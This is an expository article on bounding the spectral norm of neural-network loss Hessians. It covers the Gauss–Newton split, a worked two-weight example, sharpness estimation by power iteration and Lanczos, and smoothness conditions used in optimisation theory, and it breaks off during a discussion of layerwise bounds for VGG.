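# Spectral-norm bounds on the Hessian of neural network losses

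## The Hessian of a training loss and its spectral norm

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training is a search for parameter values that make the network's errors small. The training loss L(θ) is the average penalty for the network's errors on the training examples when its parameters are θ. Gradient descent, the basic search method, computes the gradient g, which is the list of slopes of L with respect to each parameter, and moves the parameters a short way downhill. A multiplier called the learning rate scales the step.

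The Hessian of the loss describes how fast the slopes change as the parameters move. It is a square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of L with respect to parameters i and j. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. For a Hessian, this factor equals the strongest curvature, upward or downward, in any direction. A Hessian bound is a proved upper limit on that norm, at one setting of the parameters or over a region.

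Optimisation theorists want upper bounds on the Hessian's spectral norm because large steps are unsafe when curvature is high. On a quadratic function, for example, gradient descent diverges once the curvature in some direction exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate. Other research connects low curvature with good performance on new data. Researchers disagree about how much one can conclude from a proved bound in either case.

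### Curvature along a direction

For a function of one variable, the second-order Taylor expansion approximates f(x + t) by f(x) + f′(x)t + ½f″(x)t². With many parameters and a step δ, the same expansion reads

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where gᵀδ is the slope term and δᵀHδ is the sum of Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ over all pairs of parameters. Take a step of length t along a direction u of length 1. The last term becomes ½t² · uᵀHu, so uᵀHu does the job that f″ does in one dimension. It is the curvature along u.

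The order of differentiation makes no difference for a smooth loss, so H is symmetric. A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it simply multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue. If u has components c₁, c₂, … along the eigenvectors, then

uᵀHu = c₁²λ₁ + c₂²λ₂ + …, with c₁² + c₂² + … = 1.

The curvature along u is therefore a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. Its absolute value is thus at most the largest absolute eigenvalue, which is the spectral norm ‖H‖. This bound is tight because the curvature along the corresponding eigenvector has absolute value ‖H‖.

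By Taylor's theorem, the expansion is exact if H is evaluated at a certain point, usually unknown, on the line segment between θ and θ + δ. So if the spectral norm of H is at most M along that segment, the loss differs from its linear approximation at θ by at most ½M‖δ‖². A bound at θ alone gives no such guarantee, however short the step. A bound that holds throughout a region is a smoothness constant for that region.

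Sharpness is easy to confuse with the spectral norm. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) uses the term in a strict sense, to mean the largest eigenvalue of the training-loss Hessian. This equals the spectral norm unless the most negative eigenvalue is larger in absolute value. A similar exception occurred in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026), which trained a language model of 150 million parameters with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Applying the same rescaling to the Hessian gives the preconditioned Hessian, whose largest eigenvalue is the preconditioned sharpness. With 64 text sequences per training step, the negative eigenvalues of that matrix were as large in absolute value as the positive ones. With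 1,024, they were significantly larger, so the preconditioned sharpness was well below the preconditioned Hessian's spectral norm.

The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. If a network has 100 million parameters, with one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest at 0.00001, the spectral norm is 100, the Frobenius norm is 100 to several digits, and the trace is about 1,100, of which about 1,000 comes from directions that are almost flat. The trace can also be smaller than the spectral norm, because positive and negative eigenvalues cancel in the sum. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, but it can be larger by a factor of up to the square root of the number of parameters.

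### The two terms of the loss Hessian

A training loss is a composition. The model turns parameters into an output f(θ), and an outer loss ℓ turns the output into a penalty. For one example and one output, the chain rule gives the slope in parameter i as ℓ′(f) · ∂f/∂θᵢ. Differentiating again, now with respect to parameter j, brings in the product rule and yields two pieces:

∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ = ℓ″(f) · (∂f/∂θᵢ)(∂f/∂θⱼ) + ℓ′(f) · ∂²f/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ.

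The first piece is the Gauss–Newton term. It contains only first derivatives of the model, multiplied by the curvature of the outer loss. The second is the model-curvature term, which contains the model's own second derivatives weighted by the slope of the outer loss. For a model with several outputs, *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) writes the same split output by output. With J for the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the outputs, S for the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ in the outputs, and s_c for the slope of ℓ in output c,

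H = JᵀSJ + Σ_c s_c ∇²f_c.

The training loss averages this over the examples. The second term has several names in the literature, including "functional Hessian". *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) calls it the "nonlinear modeling error" matrix.

A sum of two matrices cannot stretch a vector further than the two stretches added together. This is the triangle inequality, and it lets a proof treat the terms one at a time:

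‖H‖ ≤ ‖JᵀSJ‖ + ‖Σ_c s_c ∇²f_c‖ ≤ ‖S‖ · ‖J‖² + Σ_c |s_c| · ‖∇²f_c‖.

*Closing the Curvature Gap* (Petrov, Kiselev and colleagues, 2025) begins this way when it bounds the Hessian of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. But each inequality discards information about direction, so the bound adds the full norms of two terms even when they stretch different vectors or partly cancel.

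Many authors drop the model-curvature term. One reason is that the term vanishes when the model fits every training example exactly, since the slopes s_c are then all zero. Cohen and colleagues also found, on image-classification tasks, that the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss–Newton term closely approximated the sharpness during training. But as Dauphin and colleagues point out, the dropped term is the only part of the Hessian that contains second-derivative information about the model. Omitting it may be harmless in an estimate, but it leaves a gap in a proof, because the term need not be small when the fit is not exact.

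The choice of outer loss fixes S. For squared loss, ½(f − y)² with target y, the outer curvature is 1 everywhere, but the slope f − y is unbounded. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. With two classes and a single score z, that probability is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) when the first class is correct, and the outer curvature is p(1 − p). This curvature peaks at ¼ when p = ½ and drops to 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so confident predictions shrink the Gauss–Newton term even if the model's first derivatives keep growing. The slope also never exceeds 1 in absolute value, which makes cross-entropy more convenient than squared loss for a proof.

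With many classes, softmax converts the scores into a vector p of probabilities, and S becomes diag(p) − ppᵀ. *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) gives a short argument that the norm of S is at most ½. For any vector v, the quantity vᵀSv is the variance of a random variable that equals v_k with probability p_k. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, and the squared range is at most 2‖v‖². *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proved that no smaller constant works for all p, since the norm approaches ½ when two classes share nearly all the probability equally. Many earlier papers had used 1, which doubles any Gauss–Newton bound built on it.

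(The ¼ and the ½ do not conflict. With two classes and two scores, only the difference of the scores matters, and a unit change in the pair of scores can change that difference by √2. The curvature picks up the square of this factor, and ¼ × 2 = ½.)

The simplest classifier computes its scores by multiplying an input vector x by a matrix of parameters. The scores are linear in the parameters, so the model-curvature term is zero and the Hessian's spectral norm is at most ‖x‖²/2. If every input has norm at most C, then C²/2 is a smoothness constant for the entire parameter space, but this no longer holds when the model has a second layer of weights.

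### A network with two weights

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and the result by a second weight b, and its only training example has input 1 and target 1. The output is ab and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The gradient has components (ab − 1)b and (ab − 1)a. Differentiating again gives a Hessian with b² and a² on the diagonal and 2ab − 1 in both off-diagonal entries.

The split is just as explicit. The output ab has gradient (b, a), so the Gauss–Newton term has b² and a² on the diagonal and ab off it, and its norm is a² + b². The second derivatives of ab are 0 on the diagonal and 1 off it. Multiplied by the slope ab − 1, they form a model-curvature term of norm |ab − 1|. Adding the two matrices recovers the Hessian, whose eigenvalues are

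½ [a² + b² ± √((a² − b²)² + 4(2ab − 1)²)].

In *Closed form of the Hessian Spectrum for some Neural Networks*, Singh and Hofmann derived a formula for linear networks with one hidden layer of any width, and it reduces to this one when the layer has a single unit. The eigenvalues add up to a² + b², which is never negative, so the larger eigenvalue is also the larger in absolute value, and sharpness equals the spectral norm everywhere in this example.

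| (a, b) | Loss | Eigenvalues of the loss Hessian | Gauss–Newton norm | Model-curvature norm | Triangle-inequality bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0 | 100.01 and 0 | 100.01 | 0 | 100.01 |
| (2, 0) | 0.5 | 4.24 and −0.24 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| (1/√2, 1/√2) | 0.125 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 4 and −2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 and −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

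The network computes the same function at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), since ab = 1 at both points, and the loss is zero at both. The sharpness is 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second, which makes it hard to judge a solution's quality by its sharpness. Along the curve ab = 1, the sharpness is a² + 1/a², which grows without limit as a grows. So no smoothness constant holds on the full plane, and any Hessian bound for this network has to depend on the size of the weights.

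If neither weight exceeds R in absolute value, the triangle inequality gives the smoothness constant 2R² + (R² + 1) = 3R² + 1. No smaller constant works, because the sharpness at the corner (R, −R) is exactly 3R² + 1. At that corner, both terms have their largest eigenvalue in the same direction, so the two eigenvalues add. The row for (1, −1) is the case R = 1.

Elsewhere the inequality is loose. At (2, 0) the Gauss–Newton term acts only along the b axis, while the model-curvature term acts most strongly along the diagonals, and the bound of 5 exceeds the true norm of 4.24 by 18 per cent. At (1/√2, 1/√2) the terms partly cancel along the direction (1, 1), where the Gauss–Newton term has curvature 1 and the model-curvature term has curvature −½, and the bound is three times the true norm. At (0, 0) the Gauss–Newton term and the trace of the Hessian are both zero, and all the curvature comes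 from the model-curvature term, which many analyses omit.

The diagonal of the model-curvature term can also be zero in larger networks. ReLU, a common activation function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, has second derivative zero everywhere except at its kink, where the second derivative does not exist. Dauphin and colleagues show that the diagonal therefore vanishes in practice for ReLU networks, while entries that link weights in different layers remain, as ab − 1 does here. A smoothed ReLU that bends within a window of width about 1/β has a second derivative of order β there, so the curvature in the window grows without limit as the smoothing gets finer. A proof that follows the Hessian along a step therefore needs a smooth activation function or a separate way to handle the kinks.

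### Measuring sharpness

The Hessian of a network with 150 million parameters has more than 20 quadrillion entries, and no computer can store it. Its product with a chosen vector v is cheap, however, because Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v:

Hv = d/dε g(θ + εv) at ε = 0.

*An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) credits the trick to Pearlmutter. *Taming Curvature* (2026) states that one such Hessian-vector product takes roughly as much computation as two backward passes, the passes that compute a gradient. In the two-weight network at (2, 0), moving b by ε changes the gradient from (0, −2) to ((2ε − 1)ε, 2(2ε − 1)). The gradient's rate of change at ε = 0 is (−1, 4), the second column of the Hessian.

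Power iteration uses these products to estimate the top eigenvalue. *PyHessian* (2019), a software library for this purpose, draws a random vector, scales it to length 1, then repeatedly multiplies it by H and rescales the result. Each multiplication scales the component along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the component whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value comes to dominate. The estimate at each step is uᵀHu, the curvature along the current vector u. At (2, 0), starting from the vector (0, 1), the first three estimates are 4, 4.2353 and 4.236066. The true sharpness is 2 + √5, or about 4.236068.

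The estimates rise towards the largest eigenvalue from below, because uᵀHu is a weighted average of the eigenvalues and cannot exceed the largest. The starting value of 4 is the curvature along the step that gradient descent would take, since the gradient at (2, 0) points along the b axis. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, use the term directional sharpness for the curvature along an optimiser's step divided by the slope along that step. For plain gradient descent, this is also a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it never exceeds the sharpness.

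Power iteration converges faster when the gap between the two largest eigenvalues is wider. In a space of many dimensions, a random starting vector is almost perpendicular to the target eigenvector. *Taming Curvature* gives the typical alignment as about 1 over the square root of the number of parameters. For matrices without negative eigenvalues, *Randomized matrix computations* (2024) derives an initial period of about log(2n)/(2γ) multiplications in which the method may make no progress, where n is the dimension and γ is the relative gap. For 150 million parameters and a gap of 10 per cent, this period is about 98 multiplications.

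Power iteration can also go wrong when the Hessian has negative eigenvalues. At (0, 0) in the two-weight network, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and power iteration started from (1, 0) alternates between the two axes and gives an estimate of 0 at every step. More commonly, the method converges to a large negative eigenvalue when the user wants the largest positive one. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a study of fine-tuning language models, uses the Lanczos algorithm for this reason.

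Lanczos iteration uses the same products but keeps every direction it has visited. At each step it multiplies the latest vector by H and subtracts the parts that lie along earlier vectors to get a new perpendicular direction. After m steps it restricts H to the space spanned by the m directions, which gives an m-by-m matrix small enough for a computer to find all its eigenvalues. The largest is the greatest curvature in that space. It is at least as accurate as the power-iteration estimate from the same start and number of products, and it too cannot exceed the true value. *Uniform Error Estimates for the Lanczos Method* (2020) reviews results showing that Lanczos needs on the order of ln(n)/√ε steps to reach a relative error of ε. Power iteration without a helpful gap needs on the order of ln(n)/ε, so for an error of 1 per cent the factor multiplying ln(n) is 100 for power iteration and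 10 for Lanczos.

All this assumes exact arithmetic. Meterez and colleagues found that the basic Lanczos recurrence lost accuracy after about 100 steps, so they stored and re-orthogonalised all 1,200 of their vectors, which took about 750 gigabytes for one saved state of the model. They wanted the whole spectrum; the top eigenvalue alone needs far fewer steps. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, reached models of up to 100 billion parameters by replacing the exact derivative with the difference of two gradients taken a small distance apart. The approximation gets worse as this distance grows, but rounding error increases as it shrinks. At the best distance, they give typical errors in the Hessian-vector product of order 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic, but 10⁻² in the 16-bit format common in training. Kalra and colleagues add that fast attention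 code often lacks the second derivatives that exact products need, and that most studies of sharpness have used models with around 10 million parameters.

Computing the sharpness on a random subset of the training data introduces an error in the opposite direction. The largest eigenvalue of an average of matrices is never greater than the average of their largest eigenvalues, so the sharpness on the subset is, on average, at least as high as on the full set.

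A guarantee requires an upper bound on the spectral norm, and random sampling offers little help in finding one. *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020) notes that there is no straightforward unbiased estimator even for the largest eigenvalue of a positive semidefinite matrix. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm and is easier to estimate, because its square is the average of ‖Hx‖² over vectors x of random signs. But a finite sample gives only a statistical estimate of the Frobenius norm, which may itself be much larger than the spectral norm. Any measurement also applies to only one setting of the parameters. In the two-weight network, an exact measurement at (1, 1) gives 2, which does not bound the sharpness at (10, 0.1).

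## Why optimisation theory asks for a curvature bound

A Hessian bound limits how much the slope can change during a step of gradient descent. This gives a safe learning rate and a limit on the number of steps needed. Neither result requires the loss to be convex (bowl-shaped) or the network to be small.

### The descent lemma

Suppose the spectral norm of the loss Hessian is at most Λ everywhere on the segment from θ to θ − ηg, where g is the gradient at θ and η is the learning rate. In the Taylor expansion for this step, the slope term is −η‖g‖² and the curvature term is at most ½Λη²‖g‖². Adding them gives

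L(θ − ηg) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − ηΛ/2)‖g‖².

This is the descent lemma, on which classical convergence analysis relies (Regis and Chewi, 2026, *Rod Flow*). If η is below 2/Λ, the factor η(1 − ηΛ/2) is positive, and the step lowers the loss unless the gradient is zero. The factor is largest at η = 1/Λ, where the guaranteed drop is ‖g‖²/(2Λ). Downward curvature makes the loss fall faster, so the lemma needs only an upper bound on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, but a bound on the norm is often easier to prove.

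A one-parameter quadratic shows that the limit of 2/Λ cannot be improved. The loss ½Sx² has curvature S everywhere and gradient Sx, so each step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. With S = 4, a learning rate of 0.25 reaches the minimum in one step. At 0.4 the multiplier is −0.6, so x changes sign at every step but shrinks. At 0.5, which is 2/S, x alternates between two points forever, and at 0.6 the multiplier is −1.4 and the loss nearly doubles at each step. For this function the descent lemma holds with equality. Real networks are not quadratic, and their training often continues with sharpness at or slightly above 2/η, but a proof that uses only Λ cannot cover this case.

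Suppose that Λ is valid for every step of a run with η = 1/Λ. Let Δ be the gap between the starting loss and the lowest value the loss can take. Each step lowers the loss by at least ‖g‖²/(2Λ), and the total drop cannot exceed Δ. After T steps, the smallest squared gradient norm is therefore at most 2ΛΔ/T, so 2ΛΔ/ε² steps are enough to bring the smallest gradient norm down to ε. *Why gradient clipping accelerates training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof that this number of steps is optimal, up to a constant factor, for functions with a smoothness constant.

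The number of steps is proportional to Λ, so if the proved bound is 100 times too large, the learning rate is 100 times too small and the guarantee needs 100 times as many steps. The result also guarantees only a small gradient, not a small loss. In the two-weight network with loss ½(ab − 1)², gradient descent started at (0, 0) never moves because the gradient there is zero, although the loss is 0.5.

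Most training uses stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples. Lee, Torr and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Effects of Data Parallelism and Sparsity on Neural Network Training*, start from a standard result for this case. If the estimates are right on average and η is small enough, the expected average of the squared gradient norm over K steps is at most

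ηΛM + 2Δ/(Kη),

where M measures the noise in the estimates and is inversely proportional to the batch size. The first term does not shrink with more steps, so at a fixed learning rate, high curvature raises the level at which progress may stall. If η is tuned to K, the bound falls only as 1/√K.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether training slows as curvature rises. They removed 90 per cent of the weights from small image classifiers before training, then estimated how fast the gradient changed locally as the networks trained. Pruning raised the average estimate from 0.57 to 1.76 in a simple convolutional network and from 3.87 to 11.18 in ResNet-8. The pruned networks took about two to four times as many steps to reach the same error as the unpruned ones. This supports the link between curvature and training speed, though the estimates are local measurements and not proved bounds.

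### Deep networks have no global constant

The simplest use of the lemma would take one Λ for the whole parameter space, but the two-weight network has no such Λ, so no single learning rate is safe from every starting point. At (10, 0.2) the loss is 0.5 and the sharpness is about 100. One step with η = 0.01 lowers the loss to 2 × 10⁻⁸. With η = 0.1, the loss rises to 40, then about 2,800, then about 5 million over three steps. Yet η = 0.1 is safe close to (1, 1), where the sharpness is 2.

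Larger networks have the same problem. Patel and Berahas (2022), in *Gradient Descent in the Absence of Global Lipschitz Continuity of the Gradients*, list linear networks with three or more layers among the standard problems that lack a global Lipschitz constant for the gradient under the usual losses. Using cross-entropy does not remove the problem, even though its slope in the output never exceeds 1. *Global Convergence and Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) gives the example of a network that multiplies its input by four weights in turn, trained with cross-entropy and a penalty on the squared weights. As two of the weights grow from 0 to s, one component of the gradient changes by at least s²/2, while the distance moved is only proportional to s. The average curvature along that path therefore grows without limit as s increases.

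### Keeping training inside a region

A twice continuously differentiable loss has a finite smoothness constant on any closed, bounded region, so one fix is to work inside a ball, but the bound then covers only steps that stay in the ball. Patel and Berahas give a one-dimensional function that is a straight line with slope −10 up to x = 1 and then levels off towards −1. Its curvature is zero on the interval from −1 to 1. A gradient step of size 1 from x = 1 lands at x = 11, where the true drop is 0.99, while a calculation with Λ = 0 predicts a drop of 100.

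Projection avoids this by moving the parameters, after each step, back to the nearest point of a chosen convex set, such as a ball. Roulet and Harchaoui (2020), in *An Elementary Approach to Convergence Guarantees of Optimization Algorithms for Deep Networks*, state the resulting rate, which has the same form as before but with the smoothness constant on the set in place of Λ. They also compute that constant from the layers, given a limit on the size of each layer's weights. However, training now solves a constrained problem and may stop at the boundary, where the gradient of the loss need not be small.

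Roulet and Harchaoui instead use the set of all points whose loss is no higher than the starting loss. Gradient descent with η below 2/Λ cannot leave this set, where Λ is the smoothness constant on the set. To leave, a step would have to cross a point where the loss has returned to its starting value, and the descent lemma, applied to the part of the step up to that point, rules that out. But the set may be unbounded. In the two-weight network it contains the whole curve ab = 1, along which the sharpness has no upper bound.

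Adding a penalty of (λ/2)(a² + b²) to the loss makes the set bounded, because a² + b² can then be at most 2/λ times the starting loss. With λ = 0.0001 and a starting loss of 0.5, this gives a smoothness constant of about 10,000. The sharpness near (1, 1) is about 2, so the guaranteed learning rate is thousands of times smaller than a run staying near (1, 1) could use. Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism of bounded regions in general, because the constant can be very large, which makes the theoretical convergence rate slow.

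A proof can also show that the parameters do not travel far. At η = 1/Λ, a step of length d lowers the loss by at least Λd²/2, so the squared step lengths add up to at most 2Δ/Λ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total length of T steps is at most √(2ΔT/Λ). Training therefore stays within distance r of its start for at least Λr²/(2Δ) steps, and in that time the smallest gradient norm falls to 2Δ/r or less. To guarantee a gradient norm of at most ε, this argument needs Λ to bound the curvature throughout a ball of radius 2Δ/ε around the start. In the two-weight network Λ grows like r², so the guarantee requires a number of steps that grows like 1/ε⁴, instead of 1/ε² for a fixed Λ.

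### Letting the bound grow with the gradient

Zhang and colleagues proposed a condition that lets the curvature vary. A loss is (L₀, L₁)-smooth if

‖H(θ)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖g(θ)‖

at every θ. The function eˣ, whose second derivative equals its first, satisfies this with L₀ = 0 and L₁ = 1, although it has no global smoothness constant. Every polynomial in one variable satisfies it for some pair of constants.

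The condition leads to a new descent lemma, but the proof must bound the gradient along the whole step. Zhang and colleagues show that within a distance of min(1/L₁, 1) from the start, the gradient norm is at most 4(L₀/L₁ + ‖g‖). Substituting this into the condition bounds the curvature along the step by 5L₀ + 4L₁‖g‖, which replaces Λ. The safe learning rate is therefore smaller where the gradient is large. Gradient clipping, a common technique that shortens the step when the gradient norm exceeds a threshold, has nearly the same effect.

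With suitable settings, clipped gradient descent needs at most

20L₀Δ/ε² + 20 max(1, L₁²)Δ/L₀

steps to reach a gradient norm of ε. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate needs, on the worst function of the class, roughly L₁MΔ/(8ε²(log M + 1)) steps, where M is the largest gradient norm among points with loss no higher than at the start. Take L₀ = L₁ = 1, Δ = 10 and ε = 0.01. The limit for clipping is about 2 million steps, whatever M is. For a fixed learning rate the worst case is at least 1.6 million if M is 1,000, which proves no advantage for clipping, but about 100 million if M is 100,000. The gain is therefore largest after a bad initialisation.

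The evidence that networks satisfy the condition is mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained an LSTM, a recurrent network, on a language-modelling task and found that estimated curvature rose and fell with the gradient norm. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) cites their finding that curvature late in LSTM training could be 1,000 times smaller than at the start. For ResNet20, an image classifier, the correlation was absent under default training but appeared with clipping and a large learning rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that without clipping, only runs with small learning rates remain stable, and these never reach the regions where curvature varies much. Even where the correlation appears, it is weaker than the condition, which requires an inequality to hold around the training path.

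Later theory mostly assumes the condition. *Methods for Convex $(L_0,L_1)$-Smooth Optimization* (2024) analyses the learning rate η/(L₀ + L₁‖g‖) for convex functions. It finds that the squared distance to the solution drops by a constant amount at each step while the gradient is large, and that the method then behaves like ordinary gradient descent. *Convergence of Clipped SGD on Convex $(L_0,L_1)$-Smooth Functions* (2025) covers random batches and shows that L₁ adds only a separate term to the number of steps. *Generalized Gradient Norm Clipping & Non-Euclidean $(L_0,L_1)$-Smoothness* (2025) extends the condition to other ways of measuring the length of a step.

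But small networks violate it. The two-weight network already does, because along the curve ab = 1 the gradient is zero and the curvature is unbounded. A penalty on the weights does not restore the condition, as Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, prove with the loss

½(u·σ(v))² + (λ₁/2)u² + (λ₂/2)v²,

where σ is a smooth activation function such as tanh. At v = 0 the gradient norm is λ₁|u| and, once u is large, the curvature is u²σ′(0)² + λ₂. Doubling u doubles the gradient and roughly quadruples the curvature, so no L₀ and L₁ can work for all u. This rules out the global condition only. Zhang and colleagues' results for exact gradients need it just on and around the set of points with loss no higher than at the start. The penalty makes that set bounded, so constants exist there, but they depend on where training begins.

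### Letting the bound grow with the loss

Two groups proposed in 2025 that the bound should depend on the loss instead. Alimisis and colleagues use H₀ + H₁(L − L*), where L* is the lowest possible loss. *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) allows any positive power of L − L*. Every (L₀, L₁)-smooth function also satisfies the linear version, because if the gradient is large at a point of limited curvature, one step could lower the loss a great deal, so the loss there must be well above its minimum. Liu and colleagues give a small feed-forward network and a small recurrent network that satisfy the loss condition with a power of 3 but violate the gradient condition, even if ‖g‖ is raised to any power below 2.

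The two-weight network shows what else such a bound needs. On the curve ab = 1 the loss is zero, so no function of the loss can limit the curvature there. If |a| = |b|, however, a large weight forces a large error. Since a² = |ab| ≤ 1 + √(2L), the spectral norm is at most

2a² + |ab − 1| ≤ 2 + 3√(2L) ≤ 3.5 + 3L.

Gradient descent started with |a| = |b| keeps |a| and |b| equal at every step, so this bound holds throughout the run. Alimisis and colleagues prove similar results for deep linear networks with balanced layers. Their proofs for two-layer networks with smooth activations and for a single attention layer use a penalty on the squared weights. In these proofs, H₁ contains terms divided by the penalty strength, so the weak penalties common in practice make H₁ very large.

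If the bound on curvature falls with the loss, the learning rate can rise during training. Alimisis and colleagues analyse the learning rate 1/(10H₀ + 20H₁(L − L*)), which is small at first and grows as training proceeds. This resembles warm-up, the common practice of raising the learning rate over the first part of training. They tested a simplified loss-based schedule on language models with 70 to 410 million parameters, and it performed about as well as a tuned linear warm-up.

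The direct evidence for the bound is weaker. Estimated curvature fell roughly in line with the loss early in training, but the estimate takes the difference between gradients from two different batches and divides it by the length of the step. With clipping at 1 and a learning rate of 0.0001, no step was longer than 0.0001, so a chance difference of 0.1 between the two gradients would add at least 1,000 to the estimated curvature. In longer runs of the smallest model, curvature began to rise again after the loss had completed about 20 per cent of its total fall. An upper bound can still hold if H₀ is large enough to cover the later peak, but the largest learning rate it allows is then much smaller.

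### Curvature that the Hessian misses

All these arguments compute the change in the gradient by integrating the Hessian along the step. With ReLU activations the Hessian exists almost everywhere, but the gradient can jump at a kink, and the integral omits that jump.

Suppose a network outputs ReLU(wx), where w is its only weight, and has two training examples, x = 1 and x = −1, both with target −10. The loss, summed over the examples, is ½(|w| + 10)² + 50. Its second derivative is 1 everywhere except at w = 0, where the slope jumps from −10 to 10. Taking Λ = 1 leads to a learning rate of 1. At w = 0.1 the slope is 10.1, and the descent lemma would give a drop of about 51. Instead, the step moves w to −10 and the loss rises from 101 to 250. Gradient descent then alternates between 10 and −10 and never approaches the minimum at 0.

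Averaging over many examples makes each jump in the gradient smaller, but one step may cross many kinks. A bound on the Hessian between kinks therefore cannot justify a learning rate unless the proof also limits the jumps or shows that the step crosses no kinks. Alimisis and colleagues' bound for leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by a small slope, has this limitation. The proof compares only points so close together that every unit stays on the same side of its kink, so it bounds the curvature at a point but not the change in loss over a full step.

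Liu and colleagues estimate curvature by comparing gradients at several points along a training step. This comparison includes any jumps in the gradient between those points, which a Hessian-vector product at a single point does not capture.

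## Building a bound layer by layer

Applying the descent lemma to a network requires proving a smoothness constant for that network. A deep network has far too many second derivatives to bound one at a time, but it is a composition of simple layers. Roulet and Harchaoui bound each layer separately and combine the results in one pass from input to output. A computer can do the whole calculation, which works for any network whose layers have finite constants on the chosen region. The resulting bounds typically grow exponentially with depth. Some networks have curvature that grows this fast, but the bound is usually much too large.

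### Composing two functions

The method tracks three numbers for each function on a bounded set. The size m is the largest norm of the function's output. The Lipschitz constant K is the largest factor by which the function can multiply the distance between two inputs. The constant Λ bounds how fast the function's derivative changes, as a smoothness constant does for the loss.

Suppose f applies f₁ and then f₂. In one dimension, the chain rule gives the second derivative of f as

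f″ = f₂″ · (f₁′)² + f₂′ · f₁″,

with the derivatives of f₂ taken at the output of f₁. Replacing every factor by its largest possible value gives

K = K₂K₁ and Λ = Λ₂K₁² + K₂Λ₁,

and the same formulas hold in many dimensions. The proof also needs the size m₁, because many layers have finite constants only on bounded inputs. The product wz, for instance, has slope z in the weight w, and this slope has no limit unless z has one.

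Applying the triangle inequality to the two terms of the loss Hessian then gives SK² + sΛ as a smoothness constant for the training loss, where s and S bound the slope and curvature of the outer loss, and K and Λ bound the slope and curvature of the whole network as a function of its weights.

### Giving each layer its own weights

Each layer of a network has two inputs: the output of the layer before and its own weights. Take a fully connected layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies an activation function σ to each entry:

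z_t = σ(W_t z_{t−1}).

Assume that σ(0) = 0, that the slope of σ never exceeds 1 and that its second derivative never exceeds κ in absolute value. For tanh, κ is about 0.77. Assume also that every weight matrix has Frobenius norm at most R. Then the layer magnifies changes in its input by at most R, and changes in its weights by at most the size of its input. With these constants, the recursion of Roulet and Harchaoui becomes

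m_t = R m_{t−1}

K_t = m_{t−1} + R K_{t−1}

Λ_t = R Λ_{t−1} + 2K_{t−1} + κK_t²,

starting from m₀ = ‖x‖ and K₀ = Λ₀ = 0. K_t limits how strongly z_t responds to the weights of the first t layers together.

In the last line, RΛ_{t−1} is the curvature of the earlier layers, magnified by W_t. The term 2K_{t−1} arises because W_t multiplies a quantity that depends on earlier weights, and κK_t² comes from the activation function's curvature. ReLU has no finite κ because of its kink, so the method returns an infinite Λ for a ReLU network. Attention layers, which multiply their inputs by one another, need longer formulas but follow the same composition rule.

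We can test the bound on the two-weight network, which has no activation function, so κ = 0. With input 1 and both weights at most R in absolute value, the recursion gives K₂ = 2R and Λ₂ = 2. The slope of the loss in the output is at most R² + 1, so the bound is 4R² + 2(R² + 1) = 6R² + 2. This is twice the best possible constant, 3R² + 1, because the recursion adds the effects of the two weights as if a step of length 1 could move both by 1, while a step that moves them equally moves each by only 1/√2.

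### VGG and batch normalisation

Roulet and Harchaoui applied their method to VGG, an image classifier with 16 layers and 1,000 classes. They limited the weights of each layer to norm 1 and considered batches of 128 images. To make the network smooth, they replaced ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), whose second derivative is at most ¼. They also replaced max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch of an image, with averaging. These changes altered the estimate of K by at most one part in 10,000.

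However, the estimates can be large even with a norm limit of 1. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter to every patch of the image. With 3-by-3 patches spaced one pixel apart, each pixel belongs to as many as nine patches, so the method's bound on how much the layer can stretch its input is √9 = 3, even if the filter has norm 1. VGG has 13 such layers, so their combined factor is 3¹³, or about 1.6 million.

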